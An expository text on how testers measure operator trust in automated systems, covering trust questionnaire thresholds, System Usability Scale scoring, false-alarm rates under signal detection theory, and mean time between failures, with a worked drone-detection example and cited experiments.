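A contract might require operators to give a system an average trust score of at least 5 out of 7. Jian and colleagues proposed no such threshold, and a score of 4, the midpoint of the scale, is not known to mark the boundary between distrust and trust.

McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, with 270 people each, show how arbitrary a pass mark would be. Participants read descriptions of good and bad versions of several AI applications, including a self-driving car and a medical diagnosis app. Average scores ranged from 4.55 to 5.09 for the good versions and from 2.66 to 3.38 for the bad ones. A pass mark of 5 would have rejected four of the six good versions. A pass mark of 4 would have separated all the good versions from the bad ones, but only because the descriptions included no mediocre systems, the ones testers find hard to judge.

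The result also depends on the questionnaire. The same badly performing assistant averaged 3.45 on the long scale and 2.66 on the short one, from different groups of people. With a pass mark of 3, it would have passed on the long scale and failed on the short one. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) reports that Jian's checklist skews answers towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. If the bias is similar for every system, it largely cancels out when testers compare two versions of the same system, but it makes a fixed pass mark too easy to reach. Testers who use the System Usability Scale can compare a score with published averages for other products, though those averages are not pass marks.

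In principle, researchers could derive a threshold score for a trust questionnaire as they do for a medical test. They would first judge whether each operator in a large group depended on the system appropriately, then find the score that best separated those who did from those who did not. The threshold would apply only to that system, task and level of risk, and researchers would have to derive it again after a major update. They would also need an upper limit, because too much trust would lead some operators to depend on the system inappropriately.

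Requiring a minimum score has a more basic flaw, which is that it can penalise operators for being right. If the drone system were bad at finding vehicles, operators with calibrated trust would give it a low score. A more sensible requirement would be good resolution, meaning that scores differ where the system's trustworthiness differs. Suppose the system works well in clear weather and badly in fog. One crew gives it 5.5 in clear weather and 3.0 in fog, while another gives it 5.5 and 5.3. The second crew has the higher average and would pass a requirement for a score of 5, but the first crew's trust has much better resolution.

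## System Usability Scale scores

Testers sometimes offer a usability score as evidence of trust. The score usually comes from the System Usability Scale (SUS), a set of ten statements about using a system, none of which contains the word "trust". In *The System Usability Scale*, a review of research on the scale, Lewis (2018) cites an estimate that SUS made up 43 per cent of the questionnaires given at the end of industrial usability studies. Many test teams therefore already have a SUS score, even if they did not set out to measure trust.

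### What the scale was built to measure

John Brooke developed the scale in 1984 at Digital Equipment, a computer manufacturer that was testing office software with its customers' staff. In *SUS*, Brooke (1995) explains that the staff worked through exercises for up to an hour without help and could be very frustrated by the end. He expected many of them to abandon a questionnaire of more than 25 questions, so he wanted a short one that could still show whether a new version of a product was better than the last.

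Brooke started with 50 statements and two programs, one that people agreed was very easy to use and one that was almost impossible to use, even for experts. Twenty colleagues, from secretaries to systems programmers, rated both programs on every statement. He kept the ten statements that drew the most extreme answers, which selected for statements that separate easy software from difficult software. Nobody rated a program that was easy to use but often wrong, so there is little reason to expect the ten statements to detect one.

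Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, in *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025), found no test of reliability or validity in Brooke's chapter. Lewis reports that Bangor, Kortum and Miller later found high internal consistency (alpha = 0.91) in more than 2,300 completed questionnaires. Two studies by Kortum and a colleague found reasonably strong, though "far from perfect", correlations between SUS scores and success at tasks. Usability measures in general agree less well. Hornbæk and Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, found mostly low correlations in data from 73 studies. A SUS score is therefore good evidence of how usable people think a system is, but weaker evidence of how well they perform with it.

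### Scoring

Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable, so the scorer treats them differently:

*SUS score = 2.5 × [sum of (odd answers − 1) + sum of (5 − even answers)]*

Suppose that a drone operator gives these answers:

| Item | Statement, in short | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
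| 1 | Would like to use the system frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | Unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Would need technical support | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | Functions well integrated | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Too much inconsistency | 2 | 3 |
| 7 | Most people would learn it quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | Cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | Felt very confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Needed to learn a lot first | 3 | 2 |

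The points add up to 31, so the score is 77.5. If the operator had strongly disagreed with item 9, the points would have fallen to 28 and the score to 70, still above the average of 68 that testers often quote. No single item can change the score by more than 10 points, so an operator with no confidence at all could still give the system a score of 90 by giving the best possible answer to every other item. In Brooke's worked example, the respondent strongly agreed with item 9 but the score was only 55.

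Item 9, "I felt very confident using the system", would not measure trust even if it were reported separately. Brooke warns that scores for individual items are not meaningful on their own. This item could also describe either confidence in the drone's alerts or confidence in one's own ability to work the controls. A well-trained operator who thinks the alerts are poor might still mark 5, "strongly agree".

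### Where the average of 68 comes from

Lewis traces the figure to Jeff Sauro, who combined other researchers' data with his own analysis in 2011. The data covered 446 studies and more than 5,000 responses. Bangor and colleagues had earlier found an average of about 70, but Sauro's set includes their data, so the two averages are not independent.

Among the studies that Lewis lists by product type, 174 of public websites averaged 67.0 and 21 of software for a company's internal use averaged 76.7. The operator's reduced score of 70 would be above average for a website and below average for internal software, but neither is an obvious comparison for a drone. Lewis warns that a new sample may not match the group that supplied the norms. Brooke thought that comparing the usability of systems with different purposes was like comparing apples and oranges, although he considered subjective ratings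 the most promising basis for such comparisons.

A SUS score also looks like a percentage, but it is not the share of users who were satisfied or of tasks they completed. MeasuringU, a user experience research company, points out that a score of 68 is 68 per cent of the maximum but falls at the 50th percentile, meaning that about half of products score lower. Someone who marks the midpoint for every statement scores 50, which is in the lowest 14 per cent in a table that Sauro and Lewis derived from the combined data. In the same table, 77.5 falls between the 80th and 84th percentiles, and 70 between the 41st and 59th. The operator's loss of confidence would therefore noticeably change the ranking, but a report that said only "above average" would not show this.

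To make scores easier to interpret, Bangor and colleagues asked almost 1,000 respondents to choose an adjective in addition to completing the questionnaire. Those who chose "good" averaged 71.4, and those who chose "OK" averaged 50.9. A score of 50.9 is poor, but some project teams took "OK" to mean that the product needed no improvement.

Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, applied this method to a questionnaire on people's inclination to trust a technology. They showed 938 people short videos about facial recognition, some about its use by police and others about payments. The respondents chose among seven phrases, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it", but the phrases formed only four groups with clearly different scores. Beltrão and colleagues recommend a moderate-to-high range of scores, because complete trust may be overtrust,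 though an unreliable system would deserve less trust. On the SUS, a higher score is better, so if the two scores rise together, the usability score may keep improving after trust has become excessive.

### Why usability appears in trust evidence

It is reasonable to expect usability and trust to be related. An operator who finds the right image at once may credit the whole system with greater ability. A clear display can also help the operator understand what the software is doing.

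*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), a framework from two US national laboratories and a university, lists usability among five dimensions that drive users' trust. The others are how well developers have characterised the system's performance, its bias and robustness, its transparency, and its safety and security. In the framework, these four contribute to the system's trustworthiness, while usability contributes directly to the user's experience, which then influences trust. Better usability could therefore increase trust without making the system more trustworthy.

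SUS scores may also reflect how easy a system is to use more than how well it works. *Perceived Usability and the Modified Technology Acceptance Model* (2020) describes three surveys in which people rated software they had used. In these surveys, usability measures tended to correlate more strongly with perceived ease of use than with perceived usefulness. A drone system's ability to find vehicles is closer to usefulness than to ease of use.

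### Studies that measured both

NASA is interested in the connection between trust and usability because astronauts on distant missions will have to reorganise their own schedules when signals to Earth take too long. In *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski tested scheduling software called Playbook with 31 people, most of whom had little planning experience. The participants dragged activities onto a timeline, and the software marked any that broke a rule. After nine trials, they completed Jian's trust checklist and the User Experience Questionnaire, which covers usability and appeal but is not the SUS.

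Trust correlated with all six parts of the usability questionnaire: attractiveness (0.69), dependability (0.67), efficiency (0.64), stimulation (0.59), novelty (0.51) and perspicuity, or how easy the software is to understand (0.41). This surprised Marquez and colleagues, who knew of little evidence for a strong relationship. The correlation with dependability is high partly because Jian's trust checklist also includes an item on whether the system is dependable. Perspicuity, probably the closest match to the SUS, had the weakest correlation. However, the correlations appear to cover only 29 people, too few to rank the six parts reliably. With a sample that size, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.41 runs from about 0.05 to 0.68.

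Average trust in Playbook was 5.94 out of 7, but the software worked reliably throughout, so the experiment could not show whether people would keep trusting easy-to-use software after it made mistakes. Marquez and colleagues recommend usability features to promote trust and suggest that these features might also help calibrate it. Features that raised trust regardless of how well the software performed would promote trust without calibrating it.

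The US Army has used the SUS alongside trust scales. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues had 45 students monitor a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers, each using one of three displays. The table gives average SUS scores and trust ratings, the latter on a short form of Schaefer's percentage scale. The students first rated their trust after seeing only a picture of the vehicle.

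| Display | SUS | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's current status | 66.5 | 65.6 | 65.3 |
| Status and surrounding hazards | 78.4 | 75.3 | 79.0 |
| Status, hazards, predictions and uncertainty | 70.4 | 73.8 | 73.0 |

The display with the highest SUS score also had the highest trust at the end, and the one with the lowest score had the lowest trust. This is weak evidence of a connection because most of the difference in trust existed before the task began. The top and bottom groups started about 10 points apart and finished about 14 apart. The differences in SUS scores were also not statistically significant, and three group averages can't show whether the individual students who found the display easier to use also trusted the vehicle more.

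Boyce and colleagues included the SUS partly to check that dissatisfaction with the interface did not cause the differences between the groups. This is a good use of the SUS in a trust study, because if two versions of a system receive different trust ratings but similar SUS scores, testers have some reason to look for a cause other than the interface.

### Easy but unreliable, clumsy but reliable

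An unreliable system can have an attractive interface, so a high SUS score is not safe evidence that trust is justified. In a doctoral dissertation on automated cars, Frison tested interfaces in a driving simulator and concluded that, in partly automated driving, usability and appearance "wrongly impact" the fulfilment of drivers' needs. A driver who has to supervise the car shouldn't feel safer because the screen looks good. Frison's finding is not a direct measurement of trust, and direct evidence from automated systems is scarce. According to *The effect of system aesthetics on trust, cooperation, satisfaction and annoyance*, most research on appearance and trust has concerned websites and mobile shopping.

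Testers could also copy that experiment's design, which varied both the appearance of a car's navigation system and its reliability (100 or 85 per cent). If an attractive but less reliable version earned as much trust as a plain but fully reliable one, testers would know that appearance was hiding the errors. A test of a single finished product cannot separate the effects of appearance and reliability.

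A low SUS score does not show distrust. Lewis cites a survey in which 866 users gave Microsoft Excel an average of 56.5, well below the typical score of 68. They may have found its menus confusing, but probably few doubted its arithmetic. Google's search engine averaged 92.7 in the same survey, which measures how easy it is to use rather than whether its results are true.

Poor usability can still stop people from using a reliable system. Marquez and colleagues mention a participant in an earlier study who had no experience with touchscreens and did not want to use the scheduling tool at all. A log would show no use, which a tester could easily mistake for undertrust. Evidence of the tool's reliability would probably not have helped this person, but an hour of touchscreen practice might have.

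Trust may also influence usability ratings. A drone operator who distrusts the alerts and opens the video for all 180 of them has much more work than a colleague who accepts them without watching the video, and so has more reason to agree that the system is cumbersome. The resulting correlation between trust and usability would look the same if a cumbersome interface had caused the distrust.

### Two scores from one session

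Participants in both the NASA and Army studies completed their final trust and usability questionnaires in the same session. Someone who is tired, pleased with their performance or eager to help the experimenter may shift both sets of answers in the same direction. This effect, called shared-method bias, can produce a correlation even if the underlying opinions are unrelated. For example, if mood accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in each score, and nothing else connected them, the correlation would be 0.40, about the same as the lowest in the NASA study.

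Careless agreement is a less likely cause, since both questionnaires mix favourable and unfavourable statements. But mixed wording does not remove the effect of a generally good or bad impression, which people who read every statement carefully will express in both questionnaires.

Testers can reduce the bias by collecting the scores on different days, or having one group of operators rate usability and a comparable group rate trust. They can then check whether versions of the system with higher average usability also have higher average trust. This would need several versions, but the result would be more useful than the NASA correlations. When 31 people rate one product, the correlation shows that those who like it more tend to trust it more, but not that making it easier to use would increase trust.

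### When there is little to operate

Brooke wrote his statements for people who were using a program to do office work. Some of the statements fit poorly when the system does most of the work itself. A pilot may think highly of software that takes control to stop an aircraft hitting the ground, but would not "like to use this system frequently". Strongly disagreeing with that statement lowers the score by 10 points compared with strongly agreeing, however good the software is.

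Other statements become ambiguous. An operator who reports "too much inconsistency" may mean that buttons change position between screens, which is an interface fault, or that the drone reacts differently to similar vehicles, which bears on trust. In the Army study, the students could only watch the vehicle and answer questions about it, so "using the system" can have meant little more than reading a display.

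Brooke's instructions tell respondents to mark the midpoint if they cannot answer an item, which pulls the score towards 50. Suppose an operator who only monitors the drone gives mildly favourable answers, worth 3 points each, to six statements and marks the midpoint for the other four. The total is 26 points and the score is 65, whereas it would have been 75 if the operator had answered all ten statements that way. The score is below 68 although the operator criticised nothing. Testers should therefore let respondents mark items as not applicable, count how often they do so, and state in the instructions whether "the system" means the display or the automation behind it.

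## False-alarm rates

A false-alarm rate, unlike a usability score, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Testers use it as evidence about trust because people tend to stop responding to an alarm that is repeatedly wrong. But the rate in a specification differs from the rate operators experience, and operators can behave quite differently with two systems that make the same number of errors.

### Sensitivity and threshold

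Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, divides the outputs of a yes-or-no system into four kinds. For the drone system's 1,000 scenes, the counts are:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle present | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| No vehicle | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections |

Two rates describe how the system performs:

*hit rate = hits / (hits + misses) = 90 / 100 = 0.90*

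*false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 90 / 900 = 0.10*

The theory assumes that the system scores each scene by how much it looks like one with a vehicle, and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Scenes with vehicles tend to score higher, but a camouflaged lorry may score lower than a shed. Because the scores overlap, no threshold can eliminate both misses and false alarms.

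Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of scenes with and without vehicles, in standard deviations. If both sets of scores follow a bell-shaped curve with the same spread, testers can calculate it from the two rates:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56*

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.9) is 1.28. A system with a *d′* of 0 does no better than chance, and Schuler describes a *d′* of 5 as near perfect. A separate quantity, *c*, gives the position of the threshold:

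*c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2 = 0*

A system with a negative *c* raises alerts readily, and one with a positive *c* raises them reluctantly. Designers can move the threshold without making the system any more sensitive. With *d′* fixed at 2.56, the drone system would produce these results:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
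| Low (*c* = −0.5) | 96 | 4 | 196 | 22% | 33% |
| Neutral (*c* = 0) | 90 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 50% |
| High (*c* = 0.5) | 78 | 22 | 34 | 4% | 70% |

All three versions are equally good at telling vehicles from everything else. A developer who had to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 to 4 per cent could raise the threshold, but the system would then miss more than twice as many vehicles. Overall accuracy would still improve, because total errors would fall from 100 to 56. A false-alarm rate therefore means little without the hit rate.

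The best threshold depends on how common vehicles are and how much each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of scenes that contain a vehicle. If correct outputs cost nothing, the system should raise an alert when:

*likelihood of the score with a vehicle / likelihood without one > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)*

At the neutral threshold, the drone system raises an alert whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. Since *p* is 0.1, this threshold is optimal only if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

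### When vehicles are rare

Suppose the drone moves to a quieter area, where only 10 of 1,000 scenes contain a vehicle. The software is the same, so the hit rate is still 0.90 and the false-alarm rate still 0.10. The system now correctly flags 9 of the 10 vehicles, but it also flags 99 of the 990 empty scenes. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, follows from Bayes' theorem:

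*positive predictive value = (p × hit rate) / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]*

*with p = 0.10: 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50 per cent*

*with p = 0.01: 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099) = 8.3 per cent*

If the scenes take ten hours to screen, the operator gets a false alarm about every six minutes and a correct alert about once every 67 minutes. A specification would usually state the false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, which sounds low because it takes into account all the empty scenes for which the system rightly gave no alert. The operator instead sees 11 false alerts for each correct one. To make half of the alerts correct again without losing any hits, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.9 per cent, which means raising *d′* from 2.56 to about 3.6.

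Schuler notes that real hazards are usually rare and that experimenters make them more common in the laboratory. Testers have good reason to do the same, since ten vehicles can take a long time to appear in a quiet area. But operators who learn during a test that half of the alerts are correct may then be posted to a place where only one in twelve alerts is correct. Testers can at least calculate the predictive value for the base rate they expect in service and warn operators about it.

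Published "false-alarm rates" need checking because authors use different denominators. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a road test in which 66 people drove 49,000 miles with a collision warning system. The system gave about one warning per 100 miles, including 0.45 false alarms. False alarms therefore occurred only about every 220 miles, but they made up nearly half of the warnings.

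Air traffic control alerts are even less accurate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that at centres handling traffic between airports, 62 per cent of alerts about converging aircraft and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether and when controllers responded, so using the estimates as evidence that controllers ignore nuisance alerts would be circular. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed the 315 conflict alerts that a West African system generated over 11 months and classed 313 as false. The system's false-alarm rate in the strict sense may still have been tiny, because that rate is a proportion of all the pairs of aircraft that passed safely, including those that triggered no alert.

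### False alarms, misses and what operators do

A false alarm gives operators reason to doubt the system's next alert, but not to doubt the system when it gives no alert, and a miss does the reverse. In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the psychologist Joachim Meyer therefore distinguished compliance (acting on an alert) from reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert). On his account, false alarms should lower compliance and misses should lower reliance.

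Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, tested how false alarms and misses affect operators in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. They flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an imperfect alarm. Participants handled failures less well when the alarm was prone to false alarms. When it was prone to misses, they did worse on their other tasks, presumably because they were watching the gauges themselves. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent.

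Participants in such studies saw only a few errors of each kind, which made small effects hard to detect. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) designed a stronger test for *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. They assigned 32 students to four groups. All the students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had no help, and the other three each had an aid that announced when the gauge had left its safe range. The gauge left that range in half of the 80 trials. One aid was always right. The other two were each right in 60 per cent of trials, and the students using them knew which kind of error to expect.

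| Aid | Correct alerts | False alarms | Misses | Seconds to report a failure after a correct alert | Correct alerts accepted | Correct silences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 96% | 93% |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 | 93% | 92% |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 | 100% | 82% |

As Meyer's account predicts, students with the miss-prone aid accepted fewer of its correct silences but responded to its alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid. False alarms slowed responses to correct alerts to 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.91 seconds for students with no aid on the corresponding trials. The delay suggests that students whose aid gave false alarms were checking the gauge before they answered.

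False alarms also seem to have reduced reliance. The aid that was prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But before any alert sounded, students with this aid controlled the joystick significantly worse than students with the perfect aid, probably because they were looking at the gauge anyway. They accepted 92 per cent of the aid's correct silences, against 93 per cent with the perfect aid, so a tester with only an override log would have concluded that false alarms did not affect reliance.

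Eye tracking in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, supports this interpretation. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms in that study drew pilots' eyes towards the raw data and away from their other tasks.

One explanation is that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and that obvious errors lower their opinion of the whole system, including the part that works. Another is that frequent interruptions could worsen joystick control, whatever the operator thinks of the system. The false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the miss group only 8. Dixon and colleagues wrote that false alarms and misses affect trust differently, but they measured only performance and did not ask the students about trust.

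The experiment's false-alarm rate was also extreme. The aid raised a false alarm in 80 per cent of the trials without a failure, far more than any buyer would accept. At less extreme error rates, false alarms are not always worse than misses. Schuler describes two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe in which student pilots watched for conflicting air traffic while doing a tracking task. They performed better with an alarm that produced four false alarms for every miss than with one that produced equal numbers of each. Gérard and Manzey, whom Schuler also cites, found that people in a simulated chemical plant responded more strongly to small differences in how often silence was correct than to differences in how often alerts were correct.

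### Equal trust, different behaviour

If false alarms do more harm because people notice them more, the difference should shrink when misses are equally noticeable. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, tested this by making both kinds of error equally noticeable to 68 people who monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani's 2025 presentation on the same experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments*, lists four conditions: an aid that was always right, and three that were right 70 per cent of the time, of which one was prone to false alarms and another to misses.

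On both Jian's checklist and Chancey's scale, trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to misses or false alarms. It grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid. But in line with Meyer's account, people complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the one prone to false alarms. A designer could therefore change how operators act on such an aid by moving its threshold, without much changing their trust scores.

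Yamani also reports a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable can statistically account for the link between two others. Trust accounted for the effect of errors on compliance but not for their effect on reliance. If that holds elsewhere, a fall in compliance is better evidence of lost trust than a fall in reliance. But the analysis can't establish cause, because the experimenters controlled the errors and not the trust. Yamani acknowledges that error rates of about 30 per cent are unrealistically high for this kind of aircraft.

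Performance can also change a great deal while trust barely differs. Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, analysed data from 140 people who searched pictures of grassland for tanks. An augmented-reality system, which overlays computer graphics on what a person sees, placed icons above tanks, but it missed some tanks for one group and marked some houses as tanks for the other. Each person used six versions of the system, which were right for 25 to 100 per cent of their targets, and rated their trust after each.

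People whose system gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as people whose system missed tanks, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Even a modest number of false alarms made them miss more tanks than they did with no system, although the system had marked every tank correctly. People whose system missed tanks never performed worse than they did without it. The two groups gave similar trust ratings throughout, so the ratings did not reflect how much worse the false-alarm group was doing.

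In one group, as the number of unmarked tanks increased, people searched each picture for longer and reported that the work was more draining. In the other, as the number of marked houses increased, people searched for less time and accepted more of the false icons. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the second group had given up. The participants were students and online workers with little at stake, so soldiers might persist for longer.

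The design may also have exaggerated the difference. In the false-alarm group, each marked house replaced one of the 36 tanks, so the least reliable version left only 9 to find, while the other group always had 36. People tend to overlook things that seldom appear, so the scarcity of tanks, rather than the false icons, may have caused some of the extra misses.

### The cry-wolf effect and its limits

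The cry-wolf effect occurs when people ignore an alarm, or respond to it slowly, because it has often been false. In the last experiment, compliance rose with the number of false alarms, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Other studies have found the effect, but it depends on what else the operator knows and has to do.

Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which people ran a simulated chemical plant with alarms that were correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. When participants couldn't check the alarms, they ignored many of the least accurate ones. When they could look at the underlying data, even with extra effort, they ignored far fewer, unless a second task kept them too busy. The same false-alarm rate can therefore produce a strong cry-wolf effect in one control room and hardly any in another, depending on whether operators have the underlying data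 and time to check it.

Air traffic controllers can check a conflict alert against the radar they are already watching. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records for 497 real-world alerts from five control facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. They judged whether controllers had responded by looking for changes in the aircraft's paths. At facilities where more alerts were false, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late. Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest effect, since they may also have differed in traffic or staffing. Wickens and colleagues also found that controllers often acted before the alert came, so a prompt response is poor evidence that they trusted it.

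The cost of a miss can also keep people responding to an alarm they don't believe. If *q* is the chance that an alert is correct, responding makes sense when:

*q × cost of ignoring a true alert > (1 − q) × cost of responding to a false one*

In the quiet area, *q* is 8.3 per cent, so the drone's operator should act on alerts if ignoring a true one would do more than 11 times as much harm as a wasted response. Sending a patrol to an empty field uses fuel and an hour of the crew's time, while ignoring a vehicle full of attackers could get people killed. An operator could therefore reasonably act on all 108 alerts while thinking that each is probably false. Their compliance rate would be 100 per cent, and a tester who used it to measure trust in the alerts would greatly overestimate that trust.

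Other operators might adjust their response rate to the alarm's accuracy. Schuler describes a model called probability matching, in which a person accepts an aid's judgement with a probability equal to the aid's accuracy. Applied to alerts alone, the model implies that an operator would accept 80 per cent of alerts if 80 per cent of them were correct. If the operator chose which alerts to accept at random, 68 per cent of the decisions would be right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80 per cent if the operator accepted every alert.

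Matching does more damage when vehicles are rare. In the quiet area, an operator who matched would accept about 9 of the 108 alerts at random, and so would act on average on fewer than one of the nine real vehicles. Compliance would fall from 50 to 8 per cent only because the alerts had become less accurate. The operator would be following the same rule as before, though a tester might see the drop as a sudden collapse of trust after too many false alarms.

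### False alarms that make sense

Signal detection theory also counts all false alarms equally, though some are easier to forgive than others. An operator can see why the drone system would flag a shipping container the size of a lorry, but learns only that the system is unpredictable when it flags a bare patch of grass.

Lees and Lee compared these kinds of error in a driving simulator. They divided 64 drivers equally among four conditions: an accurate collision warning system, no system, and two systems that gave 17 warnings each, only 5 of them for events that required a response. One of these two systems gave its other 12 warnings at apparently random moments. The second gave them when something was happening that the driver might reasonably have watched but that needed no action, such as a car parking ahead. Lees and Lee call this second kind "unnecessary" alarms.

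| Warning system | Warnings for critical events | Average trust, 1 to 5 | Braked after a needless warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 of 5 | 3.3 | – |
| Unnecessary alarms | 5 of 17 | 3.8 | 82% |
| Random false alarms | 5 of 17 | 2.5 | 35% |

Drivers who received unnecessary alarms trusted the system about as much as those whose system was always right. When a real hazard developed gradually, they braked more often than any other group, while drivers with random false alarms slowed down less and swerved more. The difference between 82 and 35 per cent overstates the effect of the alarms, since a parking car is itself a reason to brake. But drivers who received unnecessary alarms did brake more often at these harmless events than drivers who met them without a warning.

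Both systems did badly on Lee and See's performance dimension, but the unnecessary alarms helped drivers understand the process behind the warnings. This benefit may not last, since Lees and Lee's experiment was short and they warn that drivers may come to find such alarms annoying over months of use. Testers can still record what triggered each false alarm and ask operators whether they could see why it happened, because a system with many errors that operators understand may keep more trust than one with fewer errors that confuse them.

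### From the rate to a prediction

Testers who know the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate in service can calculate the predictive value of an alert, which helps to predict operators' behaviour. In Schuler's meta-analysis, the share of alerts that people accepted without checking rose by about three-quarters of a percentage point for each percentage-point increase in the share of alerts that were correct. If that relationship held for the drone, moving to the quiet area would reduce acceptance without checking by about 31 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the meta-analysis averages over very different tasks, and it doesn't show whether operators would check or dismiss the remaining alerts.

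False-alarm rates are weaker predictors of trust itself. In both the collision-avoidance and the augmented-reality experiments, people placed similar trust in false-alarm-prone and miss-prone systems that were equally accurate. A tester who knew only the false-alarm rates would have expected people to trust the miss-prone systems more.

Trust in one system may also depend on the errors of another. In Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones at once. When one drone was unreliable, people trusted and used the other less, even though it made no errors and so had a false-alarm rate of zero. Testing that drone alone would have given no reason to expect the loss of trust.

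## Mean time between failures

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average number of hours a system runs between failures, whereas a false-alarm rate counts errors per case. Testers offer MTBF as evidence about trust because they expect operators to trust equipment that keeps working.

*MTBF = operating time / number of failures*

If the drone system runs for 400 hours and fails 4 times, its MTBF is 100 hours.

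### From hours to missions

To predict anything from an MTBF, testers usually assume a constant failure rate. This means that the system is as likely to fail in its next hour whether it has been running for one hour or for 300. The chance of completing *t* hours without a failure is then:

*chance of no failure = exp(−t / MTBF)*

If failures occur at a constant rate, a system with an MTBF of 100 hours has about a 90 per cent chance (exp(−10/100)) of completing a 10-hour mission without failure. Its chance of running for 100 hours without failure is only 37 per cent, so it will usually fail before then. An operator who mistakes the MTBF for a guaranteed life will overestimate the system's reliability.

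The 90 per cent also depends on the MTBF really being 100 hours, and four failures are weak evidence for that. With a constant failure rate, the limits of the 95% confidence interval are:

*lower limit = 2 × 400 / 20.48 = 39 hours*

*upper limit = 2 × 400 / 2.18 = 367 hours*

The divisors come from the chi-squared distribution, with 10 degrees of freedom for the lower limit (twice the number of failures, plus 2) and 8 for the upper (twice the number of failures). The chance of a failure-free 10-hour mission is 77 per cent at the lower limit and 97 per cent at the upper. A commander who is told that a system is 90 per cent reliable may therefore have one that fails on anything from about one mission in 37 to nearly one in four.

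A buyer may want proof of a minimum instead of an estimate. To show with 90 per cent confidence that the MTBF is at least 100 hours, testers need a test that a system with an MTBF of exactly 100 hours would pass only 10 per cent of the time. If they allow no failures, exp(−*T*/100) must equal 0.1, so the test has to last about 230 hours. Each failure they allow makes it longer:

| Failures allowed | Hours of testing needed |
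|---|---|
| 0 | 230 |
| 1 | 389 |
| 2 | 532 |
| 4 | 799 |

The drone system's four failures in 400 hours demonstrate an MTBF of only about 50 hours at this level of confidence. But a short test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. A system with a true MTBF of 500 hours, five times the requirement, has a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in a 230-hour test.

The constant rate also lets testers add up hours from different machines, so that 23 drones flying for 10 hours each count the same as one flying for 230. That saves time, but the 10-hour flights would miss any fault that appears only after 50 hours of continuous running.

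### What counts as a failure

In the example, the 4 failures are stoppages that ended a mission. Suppose that the display also froze 12 times and recovered within a minute. The system also gets 100 of every 1,000 scenes wrong. At 100 scenes an hour, that makes 4,000 wrong outputs in 400 hours.

| What testers count | Failures | MTBF |
|---|---|---|
| Stoppages that end a mission | 4 | 100 hours |
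| Stoppages and frozen displays | 16 | 25 hours |
| Stoppages, frozen displays and wrong outputs | 4,016 | 6 minutes |

All three figures describe the same 400 hours. A developer will prefer the first, so the buyer should settle the definition before the test. The first definition is also the least relevant to trust, because operators see far more wrong alerts than stoppages. They may well distrust a system that runs for months without stopping but keeps flagging empty fields.

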